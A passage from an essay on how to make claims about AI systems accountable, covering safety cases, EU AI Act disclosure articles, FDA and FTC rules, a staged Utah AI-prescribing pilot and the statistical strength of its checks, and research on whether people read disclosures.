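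A safety case is a better fit. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Each claim rests on narrower claims, so an untested assumption shows up as a gap in the argument. AI companies have started to adopt the idea. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) announced that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and then to release.

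The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British military aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had largely assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards marked as open. They had recorded their doubts, but nobody acted on them.

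European law requires some of the same information. Under Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must give instructions to the organisations that use them. The instructions must cover the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and makes providers declare it. A hospital could get most of the clinic's table this way, but not the comparator, which neither article mentions. The instructions go to the hospital, so patients might never see them.

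As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these articles to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Anyone relying on the articles should check which dates are in force.

In the United States, a medical device's labelling is illegal if it is misleading, and leaving out an important fact can make it misleading. Draft guidance from the Food and Drug Administration in January 2025 goes further, recommending that makers of AI devices describe their data, performance and known limitations, and includes an example of a model card. However, some software that advises doctors doesn't legally count as a device, provided that the doctors can review the basis for its advice themselves, so a hospital's own treatment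 rule might fall outside these requirements.

Advertising law covers almost any product, and it is the only one of these that directly addresses the marketing claim itself. The Federal Trade Commission expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If they claim a particular kind of support, such as clinical proof, they must have it. "Mathematically guaranteed" would presumably require a proof that covers the product as sold, and few companies could produce one. But the law doesn't require companies to publish a table like the clinic's, and the FTC may act only after customers have seen the claim, as it did with Workado.

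### Loosening oversight in stages

A pilot in Utah shows how a promise can be narrow enough to check. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

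The short list improves safety more than any statement about the limits of the data would. The clinic has to trust its doctors to notice when the records don't cover a patient, whereas Nolla's system can't prescribe a pill at all.

The stages give less evidence than they might seem to. If none of 100 patients had a serious side effect, the state could be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3 per cent. After 500 such patients, the limit would be 0.6 per cent. Those limits are tolerable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but far too loose for drugs that keep someone's blood pressure up in intensive care. During the first stage, how often the doctor changes a prescription is more informative than how often patients have side effects, because the doctor should stop dangerous prescriptions before they reach anyone. This holds at least while the doctor is still reading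 each prescription carefully.

Weekly samples provide weaker evidence still. If the doctor checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1 per cent of all prescriptions were wrong, the doctor would find no errors in about four weeks out of five. Checking that many is enough to catch a sudden collapse, but distinguishing a 1 per cent error rate from a 2 per cent one would take months. A full statement for the pilot would also need to specify a comparator, perhaps an ordinary visit to a doctor, and a result that would send the system back to an earlier stage.

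### Would anyone read it?

Very few people would probably read such a statement. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visits by 48,154 people to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. The researchers concluded that this was too few to keep sellers honest for everybody else, which defenders of disclosure sometimes argue a few careful readers can do.

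This objection counts strongly against giving patients the long form but only weakly against writing it. The long form needs one competent reader with the power to stop the system, and that reader should be someone whose job includes reading such statements, such as a regulator or the hospital's safety board. Writing it can also change what the clinic does, because whoever has to fill in the entry for older patients will probably look at the 80 records.

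The other, more worrying objection is that a list of caveats can protect the people who wrote it at the expense of the people who rely on it. If B starts to fail, the clinic can point out that it never promised that future patients would resemble past ones. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can even make behaviour worse. People in their experiment estimated the value of jars of coins, with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't correct for it nearly enough.

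A reasonable test for any caveat is whether its reader can act on it. A patient can act on "Don't use this during pregnancy" but not on "Results may vary if the patient population changes," because patients can't tell whether the population has changed. The clinic can tell, since it sees every result, so the statement should include the second caveat only together with the clinic's promise to count successes after every 400 patients and withdraw the claim if there are too few.
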